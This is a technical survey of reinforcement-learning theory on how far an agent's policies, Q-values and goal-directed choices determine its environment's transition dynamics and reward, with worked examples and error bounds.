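Models of human and animal behavior often assume that an agent takes better actions more often, rather than always taking the best one. In a standard version, the agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The entropy is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its choices, and as λ approaches zero the agent becomes an ordinary optimizer. Cao and colleagues give the optimal policy as

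π(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)] / λ),

where Q and V include the future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms (natural ones here) and comparing two actions removes V:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)].

Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a soft policy therefore reveals the action gaps through its probabilities. If λ = 1 and the agent takes action a 88% of the time and action b 12% of the time, action a is better than b by about 2 units of reward. An observer who doesn't know λ learns only the relative sizes of the gaps.

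If the reward is known, the n(m−1) gaps give equations for the kernel instead of inequalities, so they generally reduce the dimension of the set of possible kernels by n(m−1). A Q-table reduces it by n more because it also contains the value of each state.

With an unknown reward r(s,a), the gaps rule out nothing. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any choice of the values V, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal with those values:

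r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

They hold P fixed, but the formula gives a reward for every P, as the similar one for Q-tables does.

A reward of the form r(s) is less flexible because the action gaps must come entirely from where the actions lead. For example, if two actions have identical effects, the agent must take them equally often. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 300 independent gaps but only 99 adjustable differences between state values to fit them. This generally leaves 201 conditions on the kernel. The exception is when the agent chooses uniformly at random, because a constant V then always fits.

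The next table shows how many of the original 39,600 dimensions each of the three kinds of data generally removes for this environment.

| Data | Unknown r(s,a) | Unknown r(s) | Known reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft policy, known λ | 0 | 201 | 300 |
| Optimal Q-values | 0 | 300 | 400 |

### Recovering the reward instead

In inverse reinforcement learning, where the kernel is known, a soft policy comes much closer to determining the reward than it does to determining the kernel when the reward is known. The reward function has nm unknown numbers, and the policy places n(m−1) independent constraints on them. The remaining n degrees of freedom correspond to the free choice of V in the formula above. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, this leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward, compared with 39,300 in the kernel when the observer knows the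 reward.

The remaining freedom is closely related to reward shaping, in which a designer adds bonuses to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that, for any choice of a number Φ(s) for each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ doesn't change the optimal policies. The amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Changing V in Cao and colleagues' formula has the same effect as adding such a bonus, averaged over the possible next states.

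That average depends on P, so a different environment generally allows a different set of reward tables r(s,a). Cao and colleagues prove that two soft policies for the same reward determine that reward up to an added constant if the agents face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discounts. A second discount helps because it changes the weight of later rewards but not of the immediate one. The result requires r(s,a) to be the same in both environments. If the reward could also depend on the next state, shaping would remain undetectable in every environment with the same discount.

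The observer must also assume the right dynamics. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study observers who assume the wrong transition kernel, when rewards can depend on the next state. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that even a slightly wrong kernel makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5. Using an inferred reward in a new environment is also risky, because two rewards that explain the same behavior in one environment can be at the maximum distance of 1 in another, however similar the dynamics.

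For example, if an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the reward is 1,000 for reaching A and −1,000 for reaching B, the average reward is 0. If the probabilities are really 51% for A and 49% for B, the average is 20.

These are worst cases, and limiting the size of the rewards would exclude many of them. If the reward has the form r(s,a) and V is fixed, a small error in the kernel changes the inferred reward only slightly. But the observer can't detect a larger error from the behavior, because whatever kernel the observer assumes, some r(s,a) fits the behavior.

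*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) estimates the reward and the dynamics together, since a policy depends on both. Benac and colleagues also tried this in a grid with 25 states. Their method kept the kernel close to the recorded transitions and the reward close to an initial guess of 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Planning with the result gave a near-optimal action in 73% of states, the same as when the method had the true reward. The initial guess was correct about the goal and left out only the penalties for moving and for crossing certain squares.

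## How Q-values for several tasks narrow down the dynamics

A Q-table for one known reward function leaves n−2 of the n transition probabilities free for each state-action pair. A Q-table for a second task in the same environment adds another equation for the same probabilities, and enough tasks can determine them uniquely.

### One equation per task

The n probabilities P(s′|s,a) for one state and action form a row of the kernel, which has nm rows in total. For task i, with known reward r_i and optimal values V_i, the Bellman equation becomes

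Σ P(s′|s,a) V_i(s′) = [Q_i(s,a) − r_i(s,a)] / γ.

As with a single task, the observer can calculate the average of the test function V_i under each unknown row, so each task adds one linear equation per row. The rule that each row's probabilities sum to one is another such equation, with a test function that equals 1 in every state.

A task adds information only if its test function is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones and this constant function. For example, doubling every reward and adding 1 doubles every value and adds 1/(1−γ) to it, so the new equation repeats the old one. Reward shaping adds no information either. When the reward depends on the next state, the test function is the reward for reaching s′ plus γV(s′). Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtracts Φ(s′) from V(s′), so the test function changes only by −Φ(s), which is the same for every next state.

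### A second task in the three-state example

In the earlier example, states 1 and 3 are absorbing. In state 2, action b leads to state 1, while action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities t, 1−2t and t. The Q-table for the first task is the same for every t.

Suppose a second task pays 1 per step in state 1 and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, state 1 is now worth 10 and state 3 is worth 0. In state 2, action b leads straight to state 1, so Q(2,b) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If b is the better action, then V(2) = 9 and

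Q(2,a) = 0.9 × [t × 10 + (1−2t) × 9 + t × 0] = 8.1 − 7.2t.

This is less than 9 for every t, so b is better. The observer can now calculate t = (8.1 − Q(2,a))/7.2. For instance, if Q(2,a) is 6.3, t is 0.25.

In the second task, the information about t is in the Q-value of an action that an optimal agent would not take. The agent's behavior reveals nothing about t, since b is optimal for every t.

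The first task's values for the three states are 0, 5 and 10. Because these are evenly spaced, moving probability in equal parts from the middle state to the other two leaves the average unchanged. The second task's values are 10, 9 and 0, so the same move lowers the average.

### Value equivalence and the number of dimensions left

Grimm and colleagues study the same equations from the point of view of an agent that learns a model in order to plan, as the game-playing program MuZero does. For a policy π, the Bellman update turns any function v of the state into a new function:

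(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)],

where the first sum is over actions and the second over next states. As before, two models are value equivalent if these updates agree for a chosen set of policies and functions. Under known rewards r_i(s,a), two kernels share the optimal Q-tables of k tasks exactly when they are value equivalent for V_1, …, V_k and all policies.

Grimm and colleagues prove that two models that agree on some functions also agree on all weighted sums of them. Similarly, if there are m actions, agreement under m policies is enough to guarantee agreement under every policy. For example, the m policies could be one that always takes the first action, one that always takes the second, and so on.

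Their dimension bound applies to j policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state, and to k linearly independent functions. If the reward is known, the class of equivalent kernels has at most

n(nm − jk)

dimensions. Q-tables cover every action, so here j = m and the bound is nm(n−k). The exact count is

nm(n−1−k),

provided that the k test functions and the constant function are linearly independent and that some kernel with only positive probabilities fits all the tables. As with one task, the bound is larger by one dimension per row because it doesn't use the rule that probabilities sum to one. If the constant function is already a weighted sum of the test functions, the k equations by themselves force each row to sum to one, and the bound is exact.

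For an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the two formulas give:

| Tasks | Exact number of dimensions left | Bound of Grimm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,200 | 39,600 |
| 10 | 35,600 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| 98 | 400 | 800 |
| 99 | 0 | 400 |

Each task removes 400 dimensions, so even after 98 tasks every row still has one free dimension. The remaining environments can also be very different from the real one. By the argument used earlier for a single task, the class for k tasks always contains an environment in which each action has at most k+1 possible next states. For example, if any action in the real environment might lead to any of 100 states, the class for ten tasks still contains an environment in which each action leads to at most 11.

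Extra tasks help only if the observer knows something about their rewards. If each reward can be any function r(s,a), every kernel still fits, as it does with one task. If the unknown rewards have the form r(s), they cancel when the observer compares actions within a state, and n−1 tasks can determine how the rows for different actions in that state differ. One row per state stays free however many tasks the observer adds, which leaves 100 × 99 = 9,900 dimensions in the environment with 100 states.

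### Deterministic environments

The count assumes that the test functions are linearly independent, but the observer doesn't choose them, because they come from the rewards, the dynamics and the agent's policy. Letcher and colleagues study when the test functions are informative enough in the case where the agent receives rewards on entering a state.

In a deterministic environment, each row has a single 1, so the observer only has to find which state it belongs to. One task is enough if no two states have the same test value r(s′) + γV(s′). This is Adamczyk's single-task condition from earlier, adapted to rewards on entry. It holds for all reward functions except a set of measure zero, which Letcher and colleagues prove by relating rewards to test functions.

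Let M(s) = r(s) + γV(s) be the test function. For a fixed policy, M(s) equals r(s) plus γ times the average of M over the states that may follow s. This system of linear equations gives exactly one M for each r and exactly one r for each M. The functions M that give two chosen states equal values form a flat subset of measure zero, like a plane in three-dimensional space, so the rewards that produce this tie also have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of states, n(n−1)/2, and finitely many deterministic policies, m^n, so the rewards that produce a tie between any two states under any deterministic policy, including an optimal one, still have measure zero.

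A maze with one rewarded goal is an exception, but adding a little random noise to each square's reward breaks every tie with probability 1. Letcher and colleagues also show that when states have positions in space, a Gaussian (bell-shaped) reward centered on a target point makes the Q-table sufficient for almost every choice of target.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner proves a related result for state values rather than Q-values. The optimal value functions of a deterministic environment, together with their rewards, determine the environment up to relabeling. One value function for each state is enough, if each comes from a task that rewards being in that state alone.

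To see why, suppose the reward is 1 in state g and 0 elsewhere, and 0 < γ < 1. A state k steps away from g has value γ^k V(g), so a state other than g has an action leading straight to g exactly when its value is γV(g). State g has an action leading back to itself exactly when V(g) = 1/(1−γ), the highest possible value. Repeating this for every g gives a complete map of which states can follow which. The map doesn't show which action makes each move, because state values don't identify actions.

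Turner also shows that value functions don't always determine the dynamics of a stochastic environment. Suppose that in some state one action leads to the left room and another to the right room. Now add a third action that flips a possibly biased coin to choose between the rooms. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of flipping the coin is a weighted average of the values of the other two actions, so it never exceeds the better one. Adding the coin flip therefore doesn't change any state's optimal value in any task. But a Q-table has an entry for the coin flip, so an observer who knows that the flip leads to one of these two rooms can calculate the coin's bias from any single task in which the rooms have different values.

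### Stochastic environments

For stochastic environments, Letcher and colleagues prove that n generic reward functions are enough to determine the kernel. An observer who uses the rule that each row sums to one needs only n−1.

In practice, designers often reward an agent for reaching particular states rather than choosing rewards at random. Letcher and colleagues therefore also consider sets of tasks whose rewards span the state space, so that every reward function is a weighted sum of them. One example is a set of n tasks, each giving a reward of 1 for entering a different state g and 0 otherwise.

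With γ = 0, the Q-value for reaching g is just P(g|s,a), so the Q-tables for these n tasks contain the whole kernel. With a larger discount factor, the Q-values also include later visits to g, which depend on what the agent does next. If the agent follows a different policy for each task, the test functions might by coincidence become linearly dependent. Letcher and colleagues show that, for given dynamics and spanning rewards, this can happen at only finitely many discount factors, whether the policies are fixed or optimal. For fixed policies, there are at most 2n(n−1) such discount factors.

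One example has three states and three actions, where each action always leads to its own state. For one particular set of policies, the three test functions are linearly dependent at γ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the Q-values still determine the kernel. The only changes to a row of the kernel that preserve all its Q-values are multiples of (−√2, 1, 1). These entries don't sum to zero, so after any such change the row's probabilities would no longer sum to one.

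A unique solution to these equations is informative about the environment only if the Q-values are accurate. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for given rewards and policies and γ above zero, almost any n tables of numbers determine exactly one solution, even if the tables are not the Q-values of any real environment. An untrained agent with random Q-values would therefore also have a unique solution. The "probabilities" in such a solution may be negative, and they need not resemble the real dynamics.

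### Environments with few possible next states

In many random environments, each action can lead to only a few states. Letcher and colleagues call an environment N-local if every action has at most N possible next states. If the observer knows which states these are, Q-values for N−1 generic reward functions are enough to determine the dynamics, because each state and action has at most N unknown probabilities, which must sum to one.

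If the observer knows that each row has at most N possible next states, but not which ones, 2N−1 generic reward functions are enough. Two candidate rows can differ in at most 2N entries. The 2N−1 test functions and the constant function give 2N equations, which for generic rewards rule out any difference between the two rows. A deterministic environment has N = 1, so one task is enough, as before.

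These numbers don't depend on the size of the environment. Consider a robot on a grid in a strong wind, where each move leaves it in place or takes it to one of the four neighboring squares. Four tasks with generic rewards are enough to determine all the probabilities, whether the grid has a hundred squares or a million. An observer who knew only that each move had at most five possible outcomes would need no more than nine tasks.

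### Many policies and discounts under one reward

Additional policies and discounts are a poor substitute for additional reward functions. In the earlier four-state environments of Letcher and colleagues, where states 2, 3 and 4 are absorbing, counting equations shows that Q-values for a single reward function never determine the transition kernel, however many policies and discounts are used.

Changing the policy or discount can change the test function's value in state 1, but it can only scale its values in the three absorbing states by a common factor. So every test function is a weighted sum of two functions. The first is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 0 in state 1 and equals the reward in the other states. These two functions and the constant function give at most three independent equations for the four unknown probabilities. A second reward function can supply the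 fourth equation.

With only two absorbing states, three equations would be enough for the three unknown probabilities, as long as the two states had different rewards.

Three states can be enough to cause the same problem for a particular reward. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering state 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead there. States 2 and 3 therefore have the same value under every policy and at every discount. The Q-values determine how likely an action in state 1 is to keep the agent there, but not how the remaining probability is divided between states 2 and 3. Adding a second task that rewards entering state 2 but not state 3 would determine that division.

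### Approximate Q-values

Trained agents rarely have exact Q-values. Letcher and colleagues measure the error by adding up the absolute errors over all tasks for each state and action, and they call the largest such total ε. For deterministic environments, they also define Δ as the smallest distance between the test values of any two states, again summed over tasks. Choosing the state with the closest test values recovers every transition correctly if

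ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm)).

Their proof establishes this condition; the printed theorem mistakenly puts the factor 1 + γm in the numerator. If the agent follows the same policy in every task, or there is only one task, m drops out of the formula. For a single task with reward r(s,a), the result matches Adamczyk's condition. No method can succeed in the worst case once ε reaches Δ/2.

A single generic reward may therefore be enough in theory but require very accurate Q-values. Suppose 100 states have values scattered at random between 0 and 10. The two closest values will typically be only about 0.001 apart, so with γ = 0.9, Adamczyk's condition requires errors below about 0.0002. If a second task gives each state another independent random value, the two closest states will typically be about 0.1 apart in total across both tasks, so adding the second task can make recovery much more reliable.

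In stochastic environments, the observer estimates each row by solving the linear equations. If M is the matrix of test functions, with one row per task, and has full rank, the total absolute error in a row of the kernel is at most

‖M⁺‖ (1 + γm) ε.

Here M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the least-squares solution. Its norm ‖M⁺‖ measures how much solving the equations can magnify errors, and it is large when the test functions are nearly linearly dependent.

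If there is one task for reaching each state and the agent follows the same policy in all of them, the bound on the error simplifies to 4ε/(1−2ε) for ε below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, this is about 0.22, regardless of the number of states. However, ε is a sum over tasks, so keeping it at 0.05 with 100 states requires an average error per task of at most 0.0005. Letcher and colleagues also prove that every method has a worst-case error of at least (1+γ)ε/2, which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9.

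In the three-state example, an error of 0.1 in Q(2,a) for the second task changes the estimate of t by only about 0.014. But if t is 0.01, the agent leaves state 2 after 50 steps on average, and an observer with this error can't rule out t = 0, where the agent never leaves.

### Continuous state spaces

Adamczyk gives a condition under which Q-values for a single task are enough to predict the next state in deterministic environments with continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of robots and vehicles. The values of any two states must differ by more than L times the distance between them, for some positive number L. If the Q-values are accurate to within ε, the error in the predicted next state is less than (1+γ)ε/(γL).

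This condition can hold on a line, but not over a whole region of two or more dimensions if the rewards are bounded. A unit square contains a grid of 10,000 points spaced about 0.01 apart. Any two of their values would have to differ by at least about 0.01L, so the values would span a range of about 100L. A grid ten times finer would require a range ten times larger, and so on without limit. Adamczyk suggests using several value functions and keeping only the next states that are consistent with all of them.

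In a stochastic environment with continuous states, each row of the kernel is a probability distribution over infinitely many states. No finite number of averages can determine an arbitrary distribution, so the results of Letcher and colleagues depend mostly on where the goals are rather than how many there are. These results cover the Gaussian reward described above and an indicator reward, which is 1 within a distance σ of a target point and 0 elsewhere. The state space has d dimensions.

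| Dynamics | Reward | Targets that are sufficient | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Indicator | All points within σ of any state | The episode ends on arrival |
| Deterministic | Gaussian | A finite set, exponentially large in d | The episode ends near the target; σ is small enough |
| Deterministic | Gaussian | 2d+1 generic points | Same policy for every target; very smooth (analytic) values |
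| Stochastic | Gaussian | All points in some open region | Same policy for every target |
| Stochastic | Indicator | All points within σ of any state | Same policy for every target |

In the proof for deterministic dynamics and indicator rewards, one can separate any two states by placing a target so that the first state is just within σ of it and the second is just outside. The first state then has a test value of 1. From the second state, the agent needs at least one more step to collect the reward, so that state's test value is at most γ.

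With Gaussian rewards, even a small region of targets is enough in a stochastic environment. The average reward under an unknown distribution varies so smoothly with the target that its values in any open region determine its values everywhere. These averages are a Gaussian blur of the distribution, and if the data has no error, the blur can be undone exactly. With real data, recovering fine detail this way would be very sensitive to noise.

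Both stochastic results require the agent to follow the same policy for every target, which excludes agents that change their behavior to pursue each goal. Letcher and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to such agents.

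## What optimal actions across many tasks reveal

Q-values for enough tasks can determine an environment's dynamics, but the optimal actions for one task reveal very little. Batra considers an observer who knows the optimal actions for every reward function of a given form. These actions usually determine the transition kernel if the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, but many kernels remain possible if it depends only on the current state and action.

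### When the reward depends on the state and the action

Suppose two kernels, P and P′, have the same optimal actions in every state for every reward function r(s,a). Batra works out what P and P′ must have in common from the rewards, mentioned earlier, that make every action optimal under P with any chosen values v(s):

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

All the actions must then tie under P′ too, although the optimal values there may be different numbers, w(s). The Bellman equation for P′ then gives

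w(s) − γ Σ P′(s′|s,a) w(s′) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state and action.

For any one policy, these are n linear equations that determine w from v, so w = Lv for some matrix L. Because all actions tie, every policy has the same value w, and so every policy gives the same L. The matrix is invertible because the equations also determine v from w. Its rows sum to 1 because a constant v makes every reward the same, and the values are then the same constant under any dynamics. Write P(s,a) for the row of probabilities for action a in state s, and L(s) and I(s) for row s of L and of the identity matrix. Solving for the rival kernel gives

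P′(s,a) = [P(s,a) + (L(s) − I(s))/γ] L⁻¹.

Conversely, any invertible L whose rows sum to 1 gives a kernel P′ with the same optimal actions as P, as long as the formula produces no negative probabilities. If V is the optimal value function under P for some reward, LV is the optimal value function under P′, so state values can differ between the two environments. The action gaps, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one, are the same in both.

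L has n² entries, and each row must sum to 1, which leaves n(n−1) degrees of freedom. If every transition probability in P is positive, small changes to L keep them positive, so the class of rivals near P has n(n−1) dimensions. The set of all kernels has nm(n−1) dimensions, so optimal actions do not reveal 1/m of them. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 90 dimensions out of 360.

This number, n(n−1), is how many transition probabilities we can vary freely, by small amounts, if we choose one action in each state. Those changes determine L, which then determines how the other actions' transition probabilities must change to keep the optimal actions the same. If P and P′ have the same transition probabilities for the chosen actions, L is the identity matrix and P = P′. An observer who already knows what one action does in each state can therefore deduce what all the others do from the optimal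 actions.

Suppose a patient is either ill or well, and a doctor chooses between treatments a and b each day. The table gives the probability that the patient is well the next day in each of two environments.

| | Ill, treatment a | Ill, treatment b | Well, treatment a | Well, treatment b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Second environment | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

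With γ = 0.9, these environments have the same optimal treatments for every reward r(s,a). Choosing b over a raises the chance of being well by 40 percentage points in the first environment but only 22 in the second. Good health lasts longer in the second, though, so the difference in value between being well and being ill is about 1.8 times as large, which exactly offsets the smaller increase.

Although the derivation uses ties, the observer doesn't need to see any. Batra shows that rewards with a single optimal action in each state lead to the same classification. A tiny bonus for the actions of one optimal policy breaks every tie in that policy's favor.

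### A third task in the three-state example

In the earlier three-state example, states 1 and 3 are absorbing. In state 2, action b leads to state 1, and action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities t, 1−2t and t. The optimal actions in the first two tasks reveal nothing about t.

Now consider a third task, which pays 1 per step in state 3 and 0.1 for taking action b in state 2. With γ = 0.9, state 3 is worth 10 and state 1 is worth 0, so Q(2,b) = 0.1. An agent that always takes action a in state 2 can expect

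V(2) = 0.9 × [(1−2t) × V(2) + t × 10], so V(2) = 90t/(1 + 18t).

At t = 0, action a only keeps the agent waiting in state 2, so b is best. At t = 1/2, always taking action a is worth 4.5, so a is best. The agent's choice changes at t = 1/882, or about 0.001.

One such task shows only whether t is above or below a threshold, but changing the bonus changes the threshold. If t is 0.25, the agent switches from a to b when the bonus passes about 4.09. An observer who finds the switching point can solve for t because they already know the rest of the kernel, including what action b does in state 2.

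### When the reward depends on the next state

Rewards of the form r(s,a,s′) can act as bets on what an action will do. Suppose the doctor receives 2.1 if an ill patient recovers after treatment b, loses 3 if the patient doesn't, and receives nothing otherwise. In the first environment, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2.1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.06, so the doctor should give b to ill patients. In the second, it is worth 0.42 × 2.1 − 0.58 × 3, or about −0.86, so the doctor should give them a. The observer can vary the stakes to find the odds at which the doctor switches treatments, and calculate the probability of recovery from those odds.

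Batra's general proof uses the same idea. If P and P′ give different next-state probabilities for action a in state s, some reward on the next state averages 0 under P and 1 under P′. If the agent receives this reward only for taking action a in state s, and 0 otherwise, every action is optimal under P, but under P′ action a is strictly better than the alternatives in s. The optimal actions for all rewards r(s,a,s′) therefore determine every row of the kernel at any state with at least two actions.

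If a state has only one action, the agent's behavior there reveals nothing about that state's transition probabilities. But these probabilities can affect choices in other states, and optimal actions there reveal them unless rewarding visits to the single-action state never changes which actions are optimal. This can happen, for example, when the agent's only choice anywhere is between two actions with identical effects. Batra proves that such cases have measure zero among kernels with positive probabilities, as long as at least one state offers a choice.

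### When the reward depends only on the state

Optimal actions reveal less about the dynamics when rewards have the form r(s) than when they have the form r(s,a). Batra gives an example with two states and two actions. The table shows the probability of moving to state 2.

| | State 1, action a | State 1, action b | State 2, action a | State 2, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
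| P′ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In both environments, b is more likely than a to lead to state 2 from either state. As in the earlier example with two states and two actions, the state with the higher reward is always the more valuable one, so the agent takes b everywhere if that is state 2 and a everywhere if it is state 1. To see why the exact probabilities make no difference, let D = V(2) − V(1), and let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of moving to state 2 from states 1 and 2 under the best action. Subtracting the Bellman equations for the two states gives

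D = [r(2) − r(1)] / [1 − γ(x₂ − x₁)].

The denominator is always positive, so D has the same sign as r(2) − r(1). A single task with unequal rewards reveals which action is more likely to lead to state 2 from each state, and further tasks of this form reveal nothing more.

A reward that also depends on the action can distinguish the two kernels. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 2 and loses 0.3 each time it takes action b. Under P, b is optimal in state 1, where it has the larger effect, but not in state 2. Under P′, b is never optimal.

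For more than two states, Batra gives a finite test of whether two kernels have the same optimal actions for all rewards r(s). They do exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of rewards under both kernels, and a finite list of linear inequalities describes each set. Finding a direct formula for all kernels with the same optimal actions as a given one, like the formula with the matrix L, remains an open problem. With 10 states and 4 actions, optimal actions for rewards r(s) leave at least 90 of the 360 dimensions undetermined near a kernel with positive probabilities, because they give no more information than optimal actions for rewards r(s,a).

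### Agents with goals instead of rewards

Richens and colleagues study agents that receive goals rather than reward functions. A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal can require a sequence of these subgoals, and its depth d is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative.

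The agent observes the state, can remember the past and chooses its actions deterministically. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. (The three-state example doesn't qualify, because its agent can't leave states 1 and 3.) The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth d, its probability of success is at least (1−δ) times the highest possible.

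Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability P(s′|s,a), written P for short, with an error of at most

√[2P(1−P) / ((d−1)(1−δ))].

If P = 0.5, d = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105.

### How either-or goals measure a probability

The proof turns the agent's first action into a bet. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to s′. An attempt consists of going to s, taking action a and seeing whether the next state is s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

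- start with action a, then make N attempts with at most k successes; or
- start with action b, then make N attempts with more than k successes.

The agent can always get back to s and has no deadline, so it can always complete the N attempts. It can't influence the number that succeed, X, which has a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability p. The best first action is therefore a if X is more likely to be at most k, and b if X is more likely to be larger.

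As k rises from 0 to N, an optimal agent switches from betting on "more than k" successes to betting on "at most k". It switches at the median of X, which is within 1 of Np, so dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of p. With 25 attempts and p = 0.5, the agent bets on more than k successes when k is 11 or less, and on at most k when k is 13 or more. At k = 12 both bets are equally likely to win, so the agent switches at 12 or 13, and the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

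An agent with a positive failure rate can choose the less likely side, but only if that side is at least 1−δ times as likely as the other. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, the chosen side must have a probability of at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), which is about 0.474 for δ = 0.1. At the switching point k*, both X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* must be at least this likely. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the probability that X is z or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1+z²), and the same bound holds below the mean, so k* is at most 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations from Np.

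The standard deviation of X is √(Np(1−p)), so dividing by N gives an error of at most √[p(1−p)/(N(1−δ))]. Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for taking the action in s and one for the next state, and the first action adds one more, so the depth is d = 2N+1. Substituting N = (d−1)/2 gives the formula in the theorem.

The actual error is often well below the bound. In the example with 25 attempts, the two sides have probabilities of 0.345 and 0.655 at k = 11, so an agent with δ = 0.1 still has to choose the likelier one. It switches at k = 12 or 13, as an optimal agent does, which gives an error of 0.02, compared with the bound of 0.105.

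Even an agent with a high failure rate reveals the dynamics if it can pursue deep enough goals. For P = 0.5, the error bound for an agent with δ = 0.9 and d = 501 is 0.1, slightly lower than the bound for the agent with δ = 0.1 and d = 51. Rare transitions are harder to measure. If P = 0.01, the bound for d = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.021, which is larger than P itself, so the observer might not be able to tell that the transition happens. But if P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, because an agent with δ below 1 can never bet on an impossible outcome when the alternative is possible.

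With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 combinations of state, action and next state. Trying every useful threshold for 25 attempts would take 10,000 goals. A binary search for the switching point reduces this to about five goals per combination, or 2,000 in total.

### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are competent only at one-step goals, which require the next state to be in some set G. The best action in state s is the one most likely to lead to G. If all actions in s have identical effects, every action is optimal for every G, whatever the shared transition probabilities are. Any behavior is therefore consistent with any values of these probabilities, so the agent's choices place no bound on any single one.

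This proof relies on ties, but ruling them out doesn't help much. Mix the real transition probabilities for each action with any other distribution C that is the same for all actions in the state:

P′(s′|s,a) = εP(s′|s,a) + (1−ε)C(s′|s), with ε between 0 and 1.

The difference between two actions' probabilities of reaching G is now ε times what it was. Its sign stays the same for every G, so the best actions stay the same too. If ε is tiny, P′ is almost equal to C, which can give any next state any probability. The agent's choices therefore reveal which action is most likely to reach each set, but not how likely any action is to reach it.

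### Why the two results are compatible

Optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) are consistent with a whole family of kernels, because an agent collects r(s,a) whatever happens next. A finite list of either-or goals can measure every transition probability, since success at such a goal depends on which state follows a particular action. Either-or goals can therefore single out a successor state, as can the rewards r(s,a,s′) that make the kernel identifiable in Batra's classification.

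The doctor's two environments have the same optimal treatments for every reward r(s,a), but the optimal bet on the outcome of a single attempt is enough to tell them apart. A doctor betting on whether an ill patient will recover after treatment b should bet on recovery in the first environment, where the probability of recovery is 0.6, and against it in the second, where it is 0.42.

One-step goals also name a next state, but reaching it counts as success whichever action led there. These goals can therefore be used to compare how likely different actions are to produce the same outcome. An either-or goal can be used to compare two outcomes of the same action, which shows whether an outcome's probability is above or below some number.

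### Random policies and simpler goals

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent chooses deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could toss a fair coin for every bet. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

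The observer now looks for the threshold at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the bound is larger. For p = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original goals combine every possible order of successes and failures, which for 25 attempts means 2²⁵, or about 34 million, sequences. Each simpler goal has only two alternatives, such as one success or q failures in a row. An optimal agent prefers the success exactly when p > (1−p)^q.

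For example, if p = 0.2, the agent prefers seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (probability 0.17). These two choices show that p is between about 0.188 and 0.203. Cifuentes proves that with deterministic agents, the error for such goals shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, faster than the 1/√N of the original bound. For agents that aren't optimal, the proof again requires δ to be below 1/2.

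*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the either-or goals. If the better side of a bet has a 75% chance, the other side succeeds a third as often, so choosing it gives a failure rate of 2/3 relative to the better side. An agent whose failure rate, measured this way, averages 5% on bets at least this clear can choose the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time. Bets with closer odds are less informative, but they make up a small share of the thresholds when N is large.

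The conclusion is weaker too, because Nayebi bounds the average error over all transitions. The estimate for any particular transition could therefore be far off. The bound also contains a term that is proportional to the average failure rate and stays the same however many attempts the goals involve.

### Hidden states

Real agents often can't observe the full state of their environment. Cifuentes shows that the theorem for random policies still holds in this case if the goals refer to the true states, even when all states look the same to the agent. Because there is no deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually visit s and take action a as often as necessary. Only its first decision matters, when it must choose the likelier side of the bet. The agent may then achieve the goal without knowing it.

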